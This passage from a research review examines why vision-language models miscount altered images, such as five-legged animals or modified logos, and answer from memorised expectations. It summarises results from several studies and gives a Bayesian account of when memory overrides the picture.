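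Li and colleagues also replaced each picture with a sentence stating the same unusual fact. When told to use this evidence, the models followed the sentence 73.9 percent of the time and the picture 45.7 percent. When told to ignore it, they did about equally well with both, at 69.5 and 68.9 percent. However, a sentence such as "the horse has five legs" states the number of legs, which the model would have to count in a picture.

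To test whether the unusual detail was still available inside the models, Li and colleagues trained an image generator to redraw pictures from the image tokens in the last layer. They trained it only on ordinary photographs so that it would not learn to add a fifth leg. They then used it on animals from *Vision Language Models are Biased*, on which the three models they tested scored close to zero. Two human annotators judged that 93.4 to 97.8 percent of the redrawn animals had the altered number of legs. SAM 3 masks of the redrawn objects also overlapped more with the altered originals (0.86 to 0.94) than with ordinary versions (0.78 to 0.83).

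This is strong evidence that the encoder had not discarded the extra leg. Li and colleagues infer that the models fail to use what they perceive, but the models may represent each leg well without computing the number of legs. Redrawing a leg requires only its position and shape, while answering "five" requires finding and counting every leg.

### Miscounting familiar animals and logos

*Vision Language Models are Biased* reports the strongest evidence that memory can override the picture. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered neutral questions about altered pictures, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Their average accuracy was 17.05 percent, and 75.70 percent of their responses were wrong answers that would have been correct for the unaltered pictures.

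| Altered pictures | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Animals with one extra leg | 2.12 |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.13 |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.25 |
| Chessboards with one piece missing or replaced | 26.25 |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.26 |
| Optical illusions | 50.87 |
| Grids with one irregular cell | 22.44 |

The overall average combines different kinds of test. The optical illusion figure includes unaltered versions, and random yes-or-no answers would score about 50 percent. The grids follow patterns invented for the benchmark, so errors there come from the neighbouring cells, not from parametric knowledge. Average accuracy across the five kinds of familiar object was 9.2 percent.

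Recognising the subject seems to influence a model's answers. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21.09 points to 38.14 percent and cut the share of usual answers from 75.70 to 35.12 percent. For the realistic pictures, a segmentation tool cut out the counted object. The background may help a model recognise a familiar scene, or a cut-out object may look strange enough that the model examines it more closely.

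A simple classifier trained on the visual encoders' outputs determined the leg count with 95.26 percent accuracy, so those outputs contained the necessary information. Telling the models to check their answers or rely only on the image helped little. People working under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 percent, so some items were difficult even for viewers with no memorised answer from training data.

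### How newer models score

Models released since then still make these errors, though the rate varies widely between tests. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models on matched pairs of generated pictures. Average accuracy was 91.6 percent on ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent on altered ones, while people remained close to perfect. Most of the wrong answers gave the usual count.

GPT-5 did worse in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), even when it received the original and altered pictures together. It answered 26.7 percent of the counting questions correctly and gave the usual answer to 72.7 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 28.5 percent correctly. Including the original picture raised these scores by 11.6 and 9.0 points, respectively, but both models still answered most of the questions incorrectly. Newer models have since replaced both and may make fewer errors.

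General weakness at counting explains only part of this. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro counted correctly in 92.2 percent of ordinary photographs with 2 to 10 objects, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 74.4 percent. With 8 to 80 objects, the figures were 51 and 24 percent. The three or five legs of an altered animal are at the easy end of this range.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) includes a more direct control. Two Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0 percent on the altered animals from *Vision Language Models are Biased* but nearly 100 percent on animal questions from a matching counting test without misleading expectations. Training them to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals raised their scores on the altered animals to between 21.8 and 34.6 percent. Their scores on other altered objects did not reliably improve, so the models had probably learned something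 specific about legs.

### Why colour and counting give opposite results

The findings are compatible if the outcome depends on how clearly the picture rules out the memorised answer. Bayes' rule gives a simple version of this idea. For an animal with five legs,

$$\frac{P(5 \mid \text{picture})}{P(4 \mid \text{picture})} = \frac{P(\text{picture} \mid 5)}{P(\text{picture} \mid 4)} \times \frac{P(5)}{P(4)}$$

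Suppose memory favours the usual answer by 10,000 to 1 for both legs and colours. A thin fifth leg, partly hidden behind the others, might favour "five" by only 50 to 1, so "four" remains 200 times more probable. A bright blue strawberry on a white background might favour "blue" over "red" by a million to 1, which makes "blue" 100 times more probable. Vision-language models may not calculate this way, but the example shows that a single mechanism can produce a memory-based answer in one case and an image-based answer in another.

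Some of the evidence fits this account. Naming the subject, which strengthens the expectation from memory, made the models' counts worse. Warning models that counts might be unusual weakens that expectation, and *CounterCount* reports that they relied more on the picture when a prompt did this. Directing the models' attention to the parts they had to count also moved answers towards the picture.

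Other results fit less well. In WhatIfVis, the models tended to answer questions about place and time from memory, even though a desert around the Eiffel Tower is hard to miss. An instruction to rely only on the image should also have helped more than it did in *Vision Language Models are Biased*.

Questions about weight require an additional step, because the model has to infer the answer from, for example, the tilt of a balance on which a pencil outweighs a basketball. Li and colleagues used only questions about place and time to train their models to follow the instructions. Average accuracy over all pairs rose from 14.7 to 52.7 percent, with large gains on colour but little on weight.

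Recognising a familiar subject may also make memory harder to suppress. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a false written statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, then either named the subject or showed its picture. They used only subjects that a model could recognise and facts that it knew. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised answer 2.2 percent of the time if the building was named and 83.0 percent if it was pictured. Their experiments suggest that a model identifies a pictured building too late for the written statement to suppress recall. The gap varied widely between questions and nearly disappeared in Gemma-3-27B. In this kind of conflict the picture supports memory, as it might when a model recognises a puma and recalls that pumas have four legs.

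The studies also selected and scored their items differently. Lietzow and colleagues kept only pictures whose new colour the model could name, while *Vision Language Models are Biased* kept pictures of altered animals whether or not the model could detect the extra leg. Ortu and colleagues scored items by comparing two words, while the counting tests graded the answer the model generated.

Making both changes to one photograph would remove many of these differences. A researcher could turn a dog blue, add a fifth leg, and ask the same model what colour the dog is and how many legs it has. If the model answered "blue" and "four", the background and the model's recognition of the dog could not alone explain why it got the colour right but not the number of legs, since they would be the same for both questions. A close-up of the legs would help show whether the model could count them.
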